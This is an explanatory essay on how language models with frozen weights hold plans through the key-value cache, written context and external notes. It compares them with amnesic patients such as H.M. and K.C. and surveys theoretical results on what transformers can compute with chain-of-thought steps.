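# Frozen weights and working memory: how language models carry out multi-step plans without learning

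## What stays fixed and what changes when a language model runs

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such programs. The developer sets the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, during training and then usually leaves them alone. Weights that stay the same while the model is in use are called frozen weights, and nothing people type into the model changes them.

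A deployed model's weights stay fixed during a run, but quite a lot else in the system can change. Some people conclude that because the model can't learn from what it is doing, it can't hold a goal or carry a plan from one step to the next. Whether that follows depends on what can change besides the weights.

### From text to the next token

Software first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The weights include a row of numbers for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the forward pass, one run of the network from input to output, starts by looking up the rows for the tokens in the text. Llama-3-70B, a model whose weights Meta has published, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a row of 8,192 numbers for each token, and about 70 billion weights in total, which take up 140 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes each (Singh, 2026, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*).

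The rows then go through a stack of layers (80 in this model). Each layer computes something from a token's row and adds the result back to it, so the row accumulates information from layer to layer. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the final layer, the network turns the last token's row into one score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The temporary numbers computed along the way, called activations, depend on the input, while the weights stay the same for every input.

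Most of the work inside a layer treats each token separately. Attention is the part where information moves between tokens. From each token's row, the layer computes three shorter lists of numbers by multiplying the row with weight matrices: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of that token and all the earlier ones, and uses the match to decide how much of each value to mix in:

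output = softmax(q Kᵀ / √d) V

Here q is the query, K holds the keys, V holds the values, d is the length of one key (128 in Llama-3-70B), and softmax is a function that turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Suppose the text is "Ana put the key in the drawer. Later she opened the". If the query at the final "the" closely matches the key at "drawer", much of the value from "drawer" goes into the row from which the network predicts the next word. Each layer does this several times in parallel, each time with a different set of matrices, called a head.

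### One token at a time

A forward pass gives probabilities for one token. To get a sentence, the software draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the input and runs the network again. This is autoregressive generation. With x for the prompt and y_1, y_2 and so on for the tokens produced so far, it looks like this:

y_t ~ p_θ( · | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

The sign ~ means "drawn from", and θ stands for all the weights together. θ is written without a t because the weights are the same at the thousandth token as at the first. Over that span, the context to the right of the bar grows by 999 tokens. The probabilities depend on both the weights and the context, so a model's behaviour can change a great deal during a run even though its weights don't. For example, if the first line says that all prices are in yen, the model can work in yen forty lines later. Researchers call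 this kind of change in-context learning.

Randomness enters when the software draws the next token. Users can remove it by having the software always take the most probable token, but commercial services can still give different answers to the same question. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation to how servers batch requests. The forward pass itself contains no randomness, so a server given exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same output. But a server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size depends on how many other people are online, which a user can't control. The batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because the chip rounds its sums, a different order can give a slightly different result.

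### Four places where information can sit

During a run, there are four places to look for anything that a model might be said to remember.

| Place | What writes it | How long it lasts | What erases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training | As long as that version of the model is in use | Further training, or a replacement model |
| Activations, including the key-value cache | Each forward pass | Mostly a single pass; cached keys and values stay as long as the server keeps them | The end of the pass; a server freeing up memory |
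| Text of the context | Users, developers, tools and the model itself | The conversation or task, within a maximum length | Cutting, summarising, or starting a new conversation |
| External memory | The model through its tools, people, other programs | Possibly for years | Deleting or overwriting the file |

The context is the text that a model can read when it produces the next token, and the context window is the maximum length of that text. Everything in the context can influence the next token, but the context is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves it. External memory means files, databases or notes outside the context. These remain after the conversation ends, but they cannot influence the next token until software copies them into the context.

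To generate token 5,001, a model needs the keys and values of the 5,000 tokens before it. These don't change when a new token arrives, because tokens attend only backwards, so a server computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache. According to *Beyond Speedup* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attention work per step is proportional to the square of the text's length without a cache, and to the length itself with one.

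The cost is memory. For the standard design, the number of bytes per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

where the 2 covers keys and values. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and stores each number in 2 bytes. That gives 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes for every token. A text of 100,000 tokens needs about 33 GB. At roughly 427,000 tokens, by Singh's calculation, the cache has grown as big as the weights, and at a million it is more than twice their size. The frozen part of the system is then the smaller part.

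Those gigabytes don't measure how much content a model remembers, because the figure also depends on how the model stores keys and values. Llama-2-13B is older and much smaller than Llama-3-70B but needs two and a half times as many bytes per token, because each of its 40 heads has its own keys and values. DeepSeek-V2 stores a compressed version and uses about a fifth as many bytes per token as Llama-3-70B (the formula doesn't apply to it without changes).

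A cache can also persist after a reply ends. Singh describes serving systems that keep the cache for the opening of a text and reuse it for any later request that begins the same way, deleting whatever has gone unused the longest. Other systems move the cache to ordinary memory or to disk and load it again when the user returns.

### What carries over from one token to the next

Language models, as companies run them, keep their working memory from one token to the next. At every step, the network adds one new key and one new value per head in every layer to a cache, and reads all the old ones. Singh describes the cache as "write-once per token and read-forever". This differs from a common picture in which the network wipes its working memory after each token and starts over with only the text.

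After choosing each token, the model discards the queries, the intermediate results within each layer, and the probabilities of the tokens it didn't choose. Layer 40 at a new token can use what the first 39 layers computed at earlier tokens, but not what layer 40 or any higher layer computed there. Only the chosen token passes from the top of the network back to the bottom, which limits what a model can compute without writing anything.

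On at least some tasks, the cache holds usable information about how a piece of reasoning is going, beyond a copy of the words. Xing and colleagues took the cached values for each token of a written solution, averaged them over the layers, and measured how the average changed from one token to the next. From these changes alone, they computed a score meant to separate correct solutions from incorrect ones. They rated how well it did so on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On TheoremQA, a set of questions that call for mathematical theorems, the cache score got 75 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the best of three scores based on the model's output probabilities got 47. On a second set, MATH, there was no real difference, with the cache score at 64 against 63.

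The picture of the wiped memory is partly true, because a server could delete the entire cache after every token and, in principle, still produce the same output by rebuilding the cache from the text and the weights. The tokens and their positions determine the rows that enter the first layer. Those rows and the frozen matrices determine the first layer's keys and values, and therefore the result of its attention and the rows that enter the second layer. The same reasoning applies through all 80 layers. In symbols, the state before token t is F_θ(x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)) for some fixed function F_θ. This holds even though tokens are drawn at random, since the result of each draw is already in the text.

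Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, checked this on six models with between 135 million and 4 billion weights. They generated 30 tokens with a cache and 30 without one, always taking the most probable token. Without the cache, the network had to process the whole text again at every step, which took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. All 30 tokens matched in all six models. They also replaced the activations from a question about France with those from "What is the capital of Australia?", and the model answered "Canberra" whichever layer they made the swap at. This second result is close to true by construction, because the swap replaces everything that the upper layers read, so they compute what they would have computed for the question about Australia.

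The experiment used a short run of thirty tokens and a small model of 4 billion weights, but the argument doesn't depend on size, so it serves more as a sanity check than as the main evidence. Most layers of Gemma 3-4B use only a sliding window of recent tokens. One of the experiment's shortcuts ignored that window when recomputing, and the model's score on a multiple-choice test fell from 49.2 to 25.0 percent, about what guessing would give. The shortcut caused the drop, since the same model matched on every token when the whole text went back through the network in the ordinary way.

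Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *The Illusion of Equivalence*. They ran three models on school mathematics problems with and without a cache, using 16-bit numbers, and report that the two texts differed in all 31,500 pairs. With 32-bit numbers, which require far less rounding, no tokens differed. They accept that the two procedures are mathematically the same and attribute the differences to rounding, which happens in a different order when a cache is in use.

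The 32-bit result supports the layer-by-layer argument. The 100 percent flip rate is harder to believe. Elsewhere in the paper, a shorter run of the 16-bit comparison has a flip rate of only about 1 percent, and in one of the models, the activations under the two procedures have almost nothing in common after the first layer. Chodavarapu and Xu measure a rounding error of 0.036 percent, and it's hard to see how an error that small could cause such a large difference so early. A mismatch between the two test programs looks at least as likely to be the cause.

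The disagreement over the percentage hardly matters for the question of memory. Rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and that token then stays in the text and changes what follows. But rounding can't keep a record of what the user asked for three pages ago. Apart from rounding noise, the token sequence determines the state.

Someone can therefore stop a model halfway through a task, discard the cache, and resume a week later on another machine with the saved text and the same weights. The only loss is the time it takes to recompute the cache. For a text of 128,000 tokens on Llama-3-70B, Singh calculates that this would take 56.9 seconds at 70 percent of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip, though he did not time it, compared with well under a second to fetch a stored cache over an ordinary link inside a server.

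Another consequence is that a plan may not be visible in the transcript, even though someone with the text and the weights could in principle recover everything in the cache. The network computes thousands of numbers from each word in each layer, and some of them may represent things that the transcript never mentions, including words that the model has yet to write.

The equivalence also holds only if the server keeps all the cached entries. To save memory, some systems permanently drop entries that look unimportant. The sentence then stays on the user's screen, but the running model can no longer access it. Qasim and colleagues tested five such methods on two small models, and even with three quarters of the entries kept, at most 28 percent of the tokens matched the normal output. This measure is strict, because one early difference affects everything after it. Singh cites a method that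 keeps about a quarter of the entries and comes close to full accuracy on collections of long-text tasks, but he warns that such methods fail abruptly when the answer depends on an arbitrary detail far back in the text.

### Writing the steps down

If the text determines the model's state, a model can change its future state by writing. Researchers began to use this systematically in 2021. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) observed that models that wrote fluent prose struggled to add long numbers or predict what a computer program would do. They trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering, which greatly improved performance on both kinds of task.

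Soon afterwards, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar effect without any training. The prompt included a few worked examples with the reasoning written out, and sufficiently large models imitated the format. With eight examples and no change to its weights, Google's PaLM 540B achieved the best result then known on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ahead of a version of GPT-3 that its developers had trained further and paired with a separate answer checker. Chain of thought is now the usual name for any intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer or action.

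The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the scratchpad, which it calls a "persistent working memory" that stores earlier results for reuse, from chain of thought, which it treats as a looser sequence. Within the loop, both are just text that the model wrote and can read again. The survey's more useful point is that neither technique checks whether a step follows from the one before, so a wrong intermediate result persists just as well as a right one.

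Written steps matter most for agents, which are language models that software runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the context. Evaluators often compare agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human would need.

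Suppose an agent has to deliver a parcel to room B, and a tool reports that the door is locked. The model writes "find key, unlock, deliver". This adds a line to the context and a few entries to the cache, but the weights don't change. The model then writes a command to search the desk. The software runs it and pastes the result, "you are holding a brass key", into the context, and the model writes "find key: done". At the next step, attention can draw on the list, the note that the first item is done, and the report about the key. "Unlock" is the first item not marked done, so a command to unlock the door becomes the probable continuation. The model uses general knowledge from training, that keys open doors and that people work through lists in order, but it gets the particular errand and its progress from the list.

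If we delete the list and the tick at this point, when the key has been found but the door is still shut, the software has to recompute the cache for everything after the list, because those cached keys and values depended on it. The model is then in exactly the state it would be in if it had never written a plan. It will probably still try the door, because the assignment, the report of the locked door and the line about the brass key are all still in the context and together make the next step obvious. If the errand had forty steps in an arbitrary order, the remaining context wouldn't make the next step obvious.

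If the software also deletes the line about the key, the agent is likely to search the desk again while already holding the key. If it deletes the assignment too, the context, the rebuilt cache and the weights contain no trace of the parcel. If the software removes the list only from the screen and keeps using the old cache, the plan survives, because later tokens still attend to the cached keys and values computed from the list. If the agent had saved the list to a file, it could read it back, provided that the remaining text points to the file, but a careless summary can omit that pointer.

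In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) describe a system that operates under this kind of deletion constantly. They trained a small language model from scratch and ran it in a loop with an external memory divided into blocks. In each round, the model receives only one block. It writes its actions, any new instructions, and a pointer to the next block. The system solved more than 99 percent of problems in two classic puzzles, restacking toy blocks and sorting a pile of pancakes by flipping the top of the pile. A version that kept its instructions in a stack and read only the top one solved the Tower of Hanoi with up to 20 disks, and the shortest solution for 20 disks has 1,048,575 moves.

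These are toy puzzles, and Futuhi and Sturtevant trained the network on the procedure for solving them, so the result provides little evidence about planning in unfamiliar situations. Still, the network kept no internal record of earlier rounds. It completed a plan of a million moves because the next instruction was always on top of the stack.

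## The comparison with amnesic patients

Some people compare a language model with frozen weights to a person who can't form new memories, and conclude that the model can't plan or have goals. Written out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. The weights of a deployed model don't change while it runs.
2. Memory requires a change of that kind. A system remembers an event only if the event altered its weights, or whatever it has in place of weights.
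3. So a deployed model has no memory of anything that happens while it runs.
4. Planning requires memory.
5. Having a goal requires being able to plan.
6. So a deployed model has no goals.

Premise 1 is true of most models in use. The comparison with amnesia is popular, but people who make it don't always go on to the later steps. In January 2023, the computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Memento and Large Language Models*, likened ChatGPT to Leonard Shelby, the hero of Christopher Nolan's film *Memento* (2000). Leonard remembers his life up to a violent attack but can't form new memories, so he relies on notes, polaroid photos and tattoos. In Barak's comparison, ChatGPT remembers what it saw in training and, after that, only a short text, at the time limited to 2,048 tokens for prompt and answer together. When he asked it for a poem about the 2022 World Cup final, played after its training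 ended, it described a generic match without naming any teams or players. He then pasted a summary of the final into the prompt as a "memento", and the next poem mentioned Argentina, France, the scorers and the penalty shootout.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also compared models with Leonard, the hero of *Memento*, in his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*. The comparison doesn't commit either man to the claims about planning and goals, and Boaz Barak argues in the opposite direction, concluding that Leonard's method is enough for any computation, however complex. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, looks at one memory cell at a time and does everything else by reading and writing.

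Stephen Downes, who writes about education, comes closest to premise 2, that memory requires changing weights. *What is agent memory?* (Downes, 2026) comments on an article that described language models as stateless between conversations and in need of an outside system to write things down. Downes objects that human memory doesn't work like that. In people, he says, "The model is the memory", and it never stops changing. He says the only separate store that people read and write is out in the world, in sticky notes, textbooks and alarm clocks. But this is a claim about people, and Downes draws no conclusion from it about plans or goals. To get from it to premise 2, someone would have to add that only a change to the model can count as memory.

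The argument also needs "memory" to mean the same thing throughout. If only lasting changes to the weights count as memory, then premise 4 has to mean that nobody can plan without making lasting changes of that sort. A weaker and much more plausible reading is that something has to store the plan while it is being carried out. But a list in the context does that, so the weaker reading gives no reason to think that a model can't plan. Amnesic patients are a natural test of the stronger reading, because they have lost much of their ability to form lasting memories.

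### What amnesia takes away and what it leaves

Anterograde amnesia is a severe impairment in forming new memories. It usually follows damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep inside each half of the brain, or to the tissue around it. The most famous patient is Henry Molaison, known as H.M. In 1953 surgeons removed part of each of his temporal lobes to treat epilepsy. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014) recounts that afterwards he no longer recognised the hospital staff and couldn't find his way to the bathroom.

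H.M. could still repeat a string of digits if nobody distracted him and the string was short enough for his immediate memory. Allen (2018), in *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia*, reports similar results from other patients on many tests of working memory, the small amount of information that a person keeps ready for use. Patients can also draw on what they knew before the injury. For example, they remember sentences better than random lists of words, as healthy people do. But after doing something else for more than about 30 seconds, many of them forget almost everything they were asked to remember.

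Patients with this kind of damage can still learn new skills through practice, including motor skills, and Allen describes this procedural learning as intact. New facts are harder, and researchers disagree about how many patients can learn them. H.M. learned at least a few. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia II* (MacKay, Johnson and Hadley, 2013) reproduces a 1970 conversation in which he knew that Americans had gone to Vietnam to fight but couldn't say when. He may have learned this from hearing it on television for years.

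Researchers also dispute whether amnesic patients' working memory is fully intact, mainly their memory of how things relate to each other. Yee, Hannula and colleagues (2014), in *Short-term retention of relational memory in amnesia revisited*, showed five patients a picture of a scene for ten seconds. After four seconds of a scrambled image, the patients saw the scene again and had to say whether one of the objects had moved. They did worse than healthy people, and when they noticed a change, they often couldn't pick out the object that had moved.

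Jeneson, Squire and others had run a similar test and found a clear deficit after 14 seconds but not after three. They argue that patients fail when a task exceeds the capacity of working memory, because healthy people then use long-term memory as well. Yee and colleagues reply that the healthy participants in that test scored 97 percent, which left little room for a small deficit to show. That's a fair point, but Yee and colleagues' own test had eight movable objects that changed places between trials. That is a lot to keep in mind, so the capacity explanation could still be right.

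MacKay and colleagues asked H.M., then about 72, to describe pictures in a single grammatical sentence that included two or three given words. He strung familiar phrases together, as in "Before at first you cross across." They counted 14 such free associations from him and none from eight healthy people, and concluded that he couldn't put together a new plan for a phrase or sentence. If they are right, hippocampal damage can spoil plans that last only a few seconds, which would support the argument against planning. But the evidence comes from one elderly man, and the people who scored the transcripts knew which were his.

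### Imagining the future and choosing for it

The patient K.C. lost his memory of personal experiences in a motorcycle accident. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him what he would be doing tomorrow, K.C. was silent for 15 seconds, then said he didn't know, though he could still say what the question had been. Tulving asked what his mind was like when he tried to think about it, and he answered "Blank, I guess". H.M. seems to have been similar, replying "whatever is beneficial" to the question about tomorrow in 1992. Mullally and Maguire treat this as an anecdote because nobody published a formal study of his ability to imagine events.

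In the first systematic study, Hassabis and colleagues (2007) asked patients with damage to both hippocampi to imagine scenes, such as lying on a beach in a tropical bay. The patients' scenes were less vivid than those of healthy people and came in disconnected pieces. They had the same trouble when the researchers supplied all the parts of a scene, although they could picture single objects well. Most of the scenes had nothing to do with the future, so the problem seems to lie in building a scene rather than in thinking about time. There are exceptions, such as P01, a severely amnesic patient who had lost half the volume of both hippocampi but could still imagine scenes.

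Some scientists and philosophers concluded from cases like these that amnesic people live in a permanent present. Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014) dispute this in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, and they list *Memento* among the places where the idea appears. K.C. told them that he could change the future "By doing different things" but couldn't change the past. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he scored in the lowest percentile for living for the moment, and his answers leaned strongly towards the future. But he couldn't picture a particular event in his own life, and Craver and colleagues think that people keep treating this one deficit as a general loss of any sense of time.

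A questionnaire records only what patients say, so researchers also tested what they choose. In these tests, psychologists offer people a choice between a smaller sum now and $100 in a year, and vary the smaller sum until both options seem equally good. If that happens at $60, the wait has taken 40 percent off the value of the $100, an effect called temporal discounting. A person trapped in the present should discount very steeply and take almost any sum now, while a person with no sense of time should ignore the wait and always take the larger sum.

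In *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2011) found that the amnesic patient K.C. discounted later rewards in a regular way and about as much as healthy people did. Craver and colleagues show his results for $100 and $2,000 over waits of up to ten years alongside those of 18 controls, and report that three other patients also chose as controls did.

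The larger follow-up, *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice* (Kwan, Craver and colleagues, 2015), compared 20 controls with six amnesic patients who had trouble imagining their futures. In the ordinary version of the task, the patients' choices did not differ from the controls'. In a second version, a cue prompted each participant to imagine a personal event at about the time the later reward would arrive. Such cues make healthy people more willing to wait, and to the researchers' surprise, they made the patients more willing to wait too.

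A second laboratory got a different result with cues. Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie (2015), in *How Do Lesion Studies Elucidate the Role of the Hippocampus*, report that cues didn't change their patients' choices. They suspect the results differ because of what the patients had to imagine. Their cues were invented events, such as spending $54 at a bar in a month's time, while Kwan's team used real plans from people's calendars, such as a granddaughter's birthday party. A patient can know that the party is coming, and that it matters, without being able to picture it. The two laboratories' results agree on the ordinary task without cues.

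Verfaellie's group later repeated the test with losses. Healthy people are less keen to put off a loss than to bring forward a gain, and the usual explanation is that they dread the wait. If dread depends on imagining the wait, amnesic patients shouldn't show this difference. But Patt, Strang and Verfaellie (2024), in *The sign effect in temporal discounting does not require the hippocampus*, found it in six patients at about the same size as in 14 controls. They think general knowledge about oneself is enough to produce the difference, because someone can know that they hate waiting for bad news without imagining the wait.

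These groups are very small. Patt and colleagues calculated that they had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between patients and controls only if it was at least 1.26 standard deviations, which is very large. The studies are good evidence that amnesia doesn't make people extremely short-sighted, but they can't rule out a moderate effect.

They also test something narrower than planning. Both sums and the length of the wait are on the screen, so a patient can choose well with a few seconds of working memory and a long-held understanding of money. Patients do much worse when they have to build up the relevant information themselves. In the Iowa Gambling Test, people draw cards from several decks and gradually learn which ones pay off. According to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, patients with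 hippocampal damage never came to prefer the good decks, even with no pause between cards. Rats with hippocampal damage become more impatient than healthy rats. Palombo and colleagues suggest this is because rats have to learn the delays and rewards from experience, while people can read them off a screen.

Damage elsewhere in the brain may harm intentions more. In *Temporal Construal Effects Are Independent of Episodic Future Thought*, Rosenbaum, Halilova and colleagues (2022) tested 21 patients and 57 controls on the common tendency to describe a distant activity by its purpose and a near one by its details. For example, "making a list" is "getting organized" next year but "writing things down" tomorrow. Most patients showed this tendency, including people who were bad at imagining the future. Some patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of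 the frontal lobes, did not. Rosenbaum and colleagues cautiously suggest that these patients have difficulty forming and keeping intentions. Other studies they cite found abnormally steep discounting after damage to the same region. So a person can have a very poor memory for events and still care about next year.

### Living by notes

Leonard's method has a real counterpart in rehabilitation. *Memory rehabilitation* (Gopi, Wilding and Madan, 2022) describes a programme by Sohlberg and Mateer that teaches patients to keep a notebook with sections for appointments, daily activities, transport, names and so on. The patient first learns what each section is for, then practises writing in it, and finally uses it in everyday life. A 19-year-old with severe memory problems needed six months of intensive training before he could use the system on his own. His memory was as bad as before, but he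 needed little help with everyday tasks and got more done at work.

That is a single case, and patients forget to look at their notebooks. Those who don't know their memory is poor also see no reason to use one. Pagers and phones partly solve the problem by sounding a reminder at the right moment. Boman and colleagues tested a home system that used sensors to detect whether someone had already done a task and reminded them if they hadn't. Four of the five participants found it helpful.

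The evidence that notes help comes from patients like these. Allen, who covers the classic research on H.M., doesn't mention him using notes or reminders, so we shouldn't picture him as a real-life Leonard.

### Patients and models compared

A patient's working memory holds only a few items, and half a minute of distraction can erase them. A model's context doesn't fade with time, and an interruption only adds text to it, though that text may mislead the model. Even the 2,048-token contexts of early 2023 held far more than anyone can keep in mind. *Memento* is therefore a poor analogy for what happens within a task, but a better one for what happens between conversations.

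Notes also work differently for a model. The 19-year-old had to learn to write things down and then remember to check. A model doesn't have to remember to check a list it wrote earlier in its context, because it attends to the context at every token. A file outside the context is more like the 19-year-old's notes, because the model has to open it. Software that inserts a reminder into the context serves the same purpose as the pager.

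The patient is clearly better off than the model only in procedural learning. Months of practice changed what the 19-year-old could do. A model with frozen weights uses its notes no better on the thousandth day than on the first, unless something outside the weights has improved. Researchers disagree about how far such outside improvements can replace learning.

Because of this difference, the patient studies can't settle whether memory requires lasting change. The patients' brains keep changing, unlike a system with frozen weights, and every skill they learn is a lasting change of the kind premise 2 requires. Psychologists do count H.M.'s ability to hold a string of digits in mind as memory, but the experimenters didn't check what happened at his synapses while he did so.

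The argument needs a strong version of premise 4, that planning requires lasting new memories of what has happened and what comes next. The patients count against it, because a man with a profound memory disorder followed a day's appointments from a notebook. He needed lasting learning to form the habit of using the notebook, but not to keep the contents of the plan, which were on paper. In a model, training supplies the habits in advance and the context holds the contents. The patients don't count against the weaker version of premise 4, that some record of the plan has to survive until the plan is finished. A distracted patient without a notebook illustrates this version, because he loses the plan.

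Premise 5, that goals require planning, is harder to judge from these cases. K.C. couldn't say what he would do tomorrow, yet he would choose a later reward over an immediate one if it was large enough. Evidently a person can care how the future turns out without being able to picture it. Whether such a consistent preference counts as a goal depends on the definition of a goal, which philosophers dispute.

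None of this is evidence that language models can plan. One patient is enough to refute a claim about what planning requires in every possible system, but K.C. weighed his future with frontal lobes and decades of experience that a network doesn't have, and no one has shown that a network has anything that serves the same function. The comparison is equally weak evidence that language models can't plan, because H.M.'s trouble imagining the future probably came from losing a part of the brain that builds scenes, and fixed weights are no reason to expect the same trouble in a program.

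## What mathematics says about a fixed network that reads its own output

A program can follow a long plan without changing any of its own instructions. Alan Turing gave an exact account of how this works in 1936, when he described what is now called a Turing machine. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a current state, which is one item from a short fixed list. For each combination of state and symbol under the head, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The table stays the same throughout the run, so the tape and the state must hold any information the machine needs later.

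Frozen weights are much like the table, and the context is much like the tape. Theorists have worked out how far this likeness goes for the transformer. It depends mostly on how many tokens the model writes before it has to answer.

### One pass through the layers

Without written steps, a model must work out its answer in a single forward pass. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers however long the text is. A longer text means more work in each layer, but the chip can do that work in parallel, because no token's computation depends on another's in the same layer. Only the layers have to run one after another. The key-value cache doesn't add sequential steps, because each layer can use only what lower layers computed at earlier tokens.

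*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys how theorists make this limit precise by comparing the network with circuits, which are loop-free diagrams of simple gates. The class TC0 contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth, where depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or majority (1 if more than half the inputs are 1). NOT takes one input, and the others can take any number. The number of gates may grow with the input length n, but no faster than some power of n, such as n³. Removing the majority gates gives a weaker class called AC0.

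A transformer that answers at once falls within TC0 because each layer can be replaced by a small circuit of fixed depth, and stacking a fixed number of these circuits keeps the total depth fixed. Attention averages over many tokens, which requires majority gates. The proof assumes that the number of bits in each activation grows logarithmically with the text length. If the number of bits stays constant, AC0 is enough.

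TC0 circuits can solve some problems that seem to need many sequential steps. One example is parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A person would read through the string and keep track of whether the count so far is odd or even, which takes n steps. A circuit can use one row of majority gates, padded with constant inputs, to test for "at least one 1", "at least two" and so on up to n. The next gates combine "at least three" with "not at least four" to get "exactly three", and do the same for the other odd counts. A final OR gate checks whether any of these is true. The circuit needs only a few levels, however long the string is.

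Counting doesn't help when order matters. Suppose a text lists a series of shuffles of five cups in a row, and the task is to work out where every cup ends up. Most theorists believe that no TC0 circuits can do this for lists of every length, but nobody has proved it. Nobody even knows whether TC0 equals P, the class of all problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length). The limits on transformers that follow from TC0 therefore depend on unproved assumptions about what TC0 circuits can't do.

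These results also concern inputs of unlimited length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) ask how long an input a fixed number of layers can handle. A network can merge neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, so 64 shuffles take six rounds. They prove that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for an input of length n (the brackets mean rounding up). This holds for every task that can be done by a finite automaton, a machine that reads the input once and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in. By that formula, 32 layers can handle 64 shuffles and 80 layers can handle 262,144. The paper's introduction gives 107 and about 440,000, apparently because it leaves out the rounding.

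Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million shuffle sequences and recorded how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 95 percent accurate. Using the best run at each depth, they found that every doubling of the length required 4.8 more layers. On their fitted line, a 24-layer model can handle roughly 310 shuffles. Doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven shuffles. On this task, adding layers helps much more than widening them, as the theory predicts.

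### What written steps add

Each written token starts another pass through all the layers, so the longest chain of dependent steps grows with every token. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much this adds to what the network can compute. The table shows their results, with one later improvement in the row for log n.

| Written steps, for an input of length n | For n = 1,000 | What the model can compute |
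|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | Everything a Turing machine can do in about n steps, including every finite-automaton task |
| Any power of n | A million for n² | Exactly the problems in P |

In 2023 Merrill and Sabharwal could show only that a model taking logarithmically many steps stays within L, the class of problems a computer can solve with just enough working memory to store a few positions in the input. L may be larger than TC0. Their 2025 paper includes a tighter result, credited to Li and colleagues, that lowers the limit back to TC0.

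A counting argument makes this plausible. A short chain of thought has few enough possible versions that a circuit can check them all at once and keep the one in which every token matches what the model would have written. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are about n¹⁷ chains of length log₂ n. That circuit would be too large to build, but the definition only requires its size to grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

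With n steps, the model can write down a running state. To find the parity of 1011, it starts by writing "even", then reads the first 1 and writes "odd", reads 0 and writes "odd", reads 1 and writes "even", and reads the last 1 and writes "odd". At each step, attention fetches one input symbol and the previous state, and the rest of the layer looks up the next state in a four-entry table. Parity doesn't require this procedure, since TC0 circuits can already compute it. But the same procedure also works for the cups, with the current arrangement as the state, and the model probably can't solve that problem without writing down intermediate states.

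The 2023 results fit into one line, in which t is the number of written steps:

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

TIME(t) stands for the problems that a Turing machine solves in about t steps, and CoT(t) for those that some transformer solves after writing t tokens. Every problem in TIME(t) is also in CoT(t), because a transformer can simulate one machine step with one token. An ordinary computer can in turn imitate the transformer by working through all its comparisons between tokens, which gives an upper bound on CoT(t), leaving out some logarithmic factors. If t can be any power of the input length n, both the lower and upper bounds become P.

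### How attention recovers the tape

A Turing machine overwrites its tape, but a model can't overwrite a token. The proof gets around this by having each token record one change, namely the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. The tape doesn't exist anywhere as a whole. To find out what is under the head, the network

1. adds up all the moves so far, which gives the head's position,
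2. finds the latest earlier step at which the head was in the same position,
3. reads off the symbol written at that step.

If there was no such step, the cell is blank or still holds its original input. The network then uses the state and the symbol to look up the next change.

A two-cell counter illustrates this. Both cells start at 0. In state A, the head is on cell 0. If it reads 0, it writes 1 and stays. If it reads 1, it writes 0, moves right and enters state B to carry the one. In state B, the head is on cell 1. If it reads 0, it writes 1, moves left and returns to state A. If it reads 1, it writes 0 and halts because the counter is full.

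| Step | State | Cell | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 | 1 | stays | A |
| 2 | A | 0 | 1 | 0 | right | B |
| 3 | B | 1 | 0 | 1 | left | A |
| 4 | A | 0 | 0 | 1 | stays | A |
| 5 | A | 0 | 1 | 0 | right | B |
| 6 | B | 1 | 1 | 0 | stays | halt |

The model writes only the last three columns, as one token per row, and has to work out the rest. At step 6, the moves so far are stay, right, left, stay, right, which puts the head on cell 1. The head was last on that cell at step 3, when it wrote a 1. So it now reads 1 in state B, and the rule is to write 0 and halt. Step 4 works the same way, with the head back on cell 0, where the 0 written at step 2 has replaced the 1 written at step 1.

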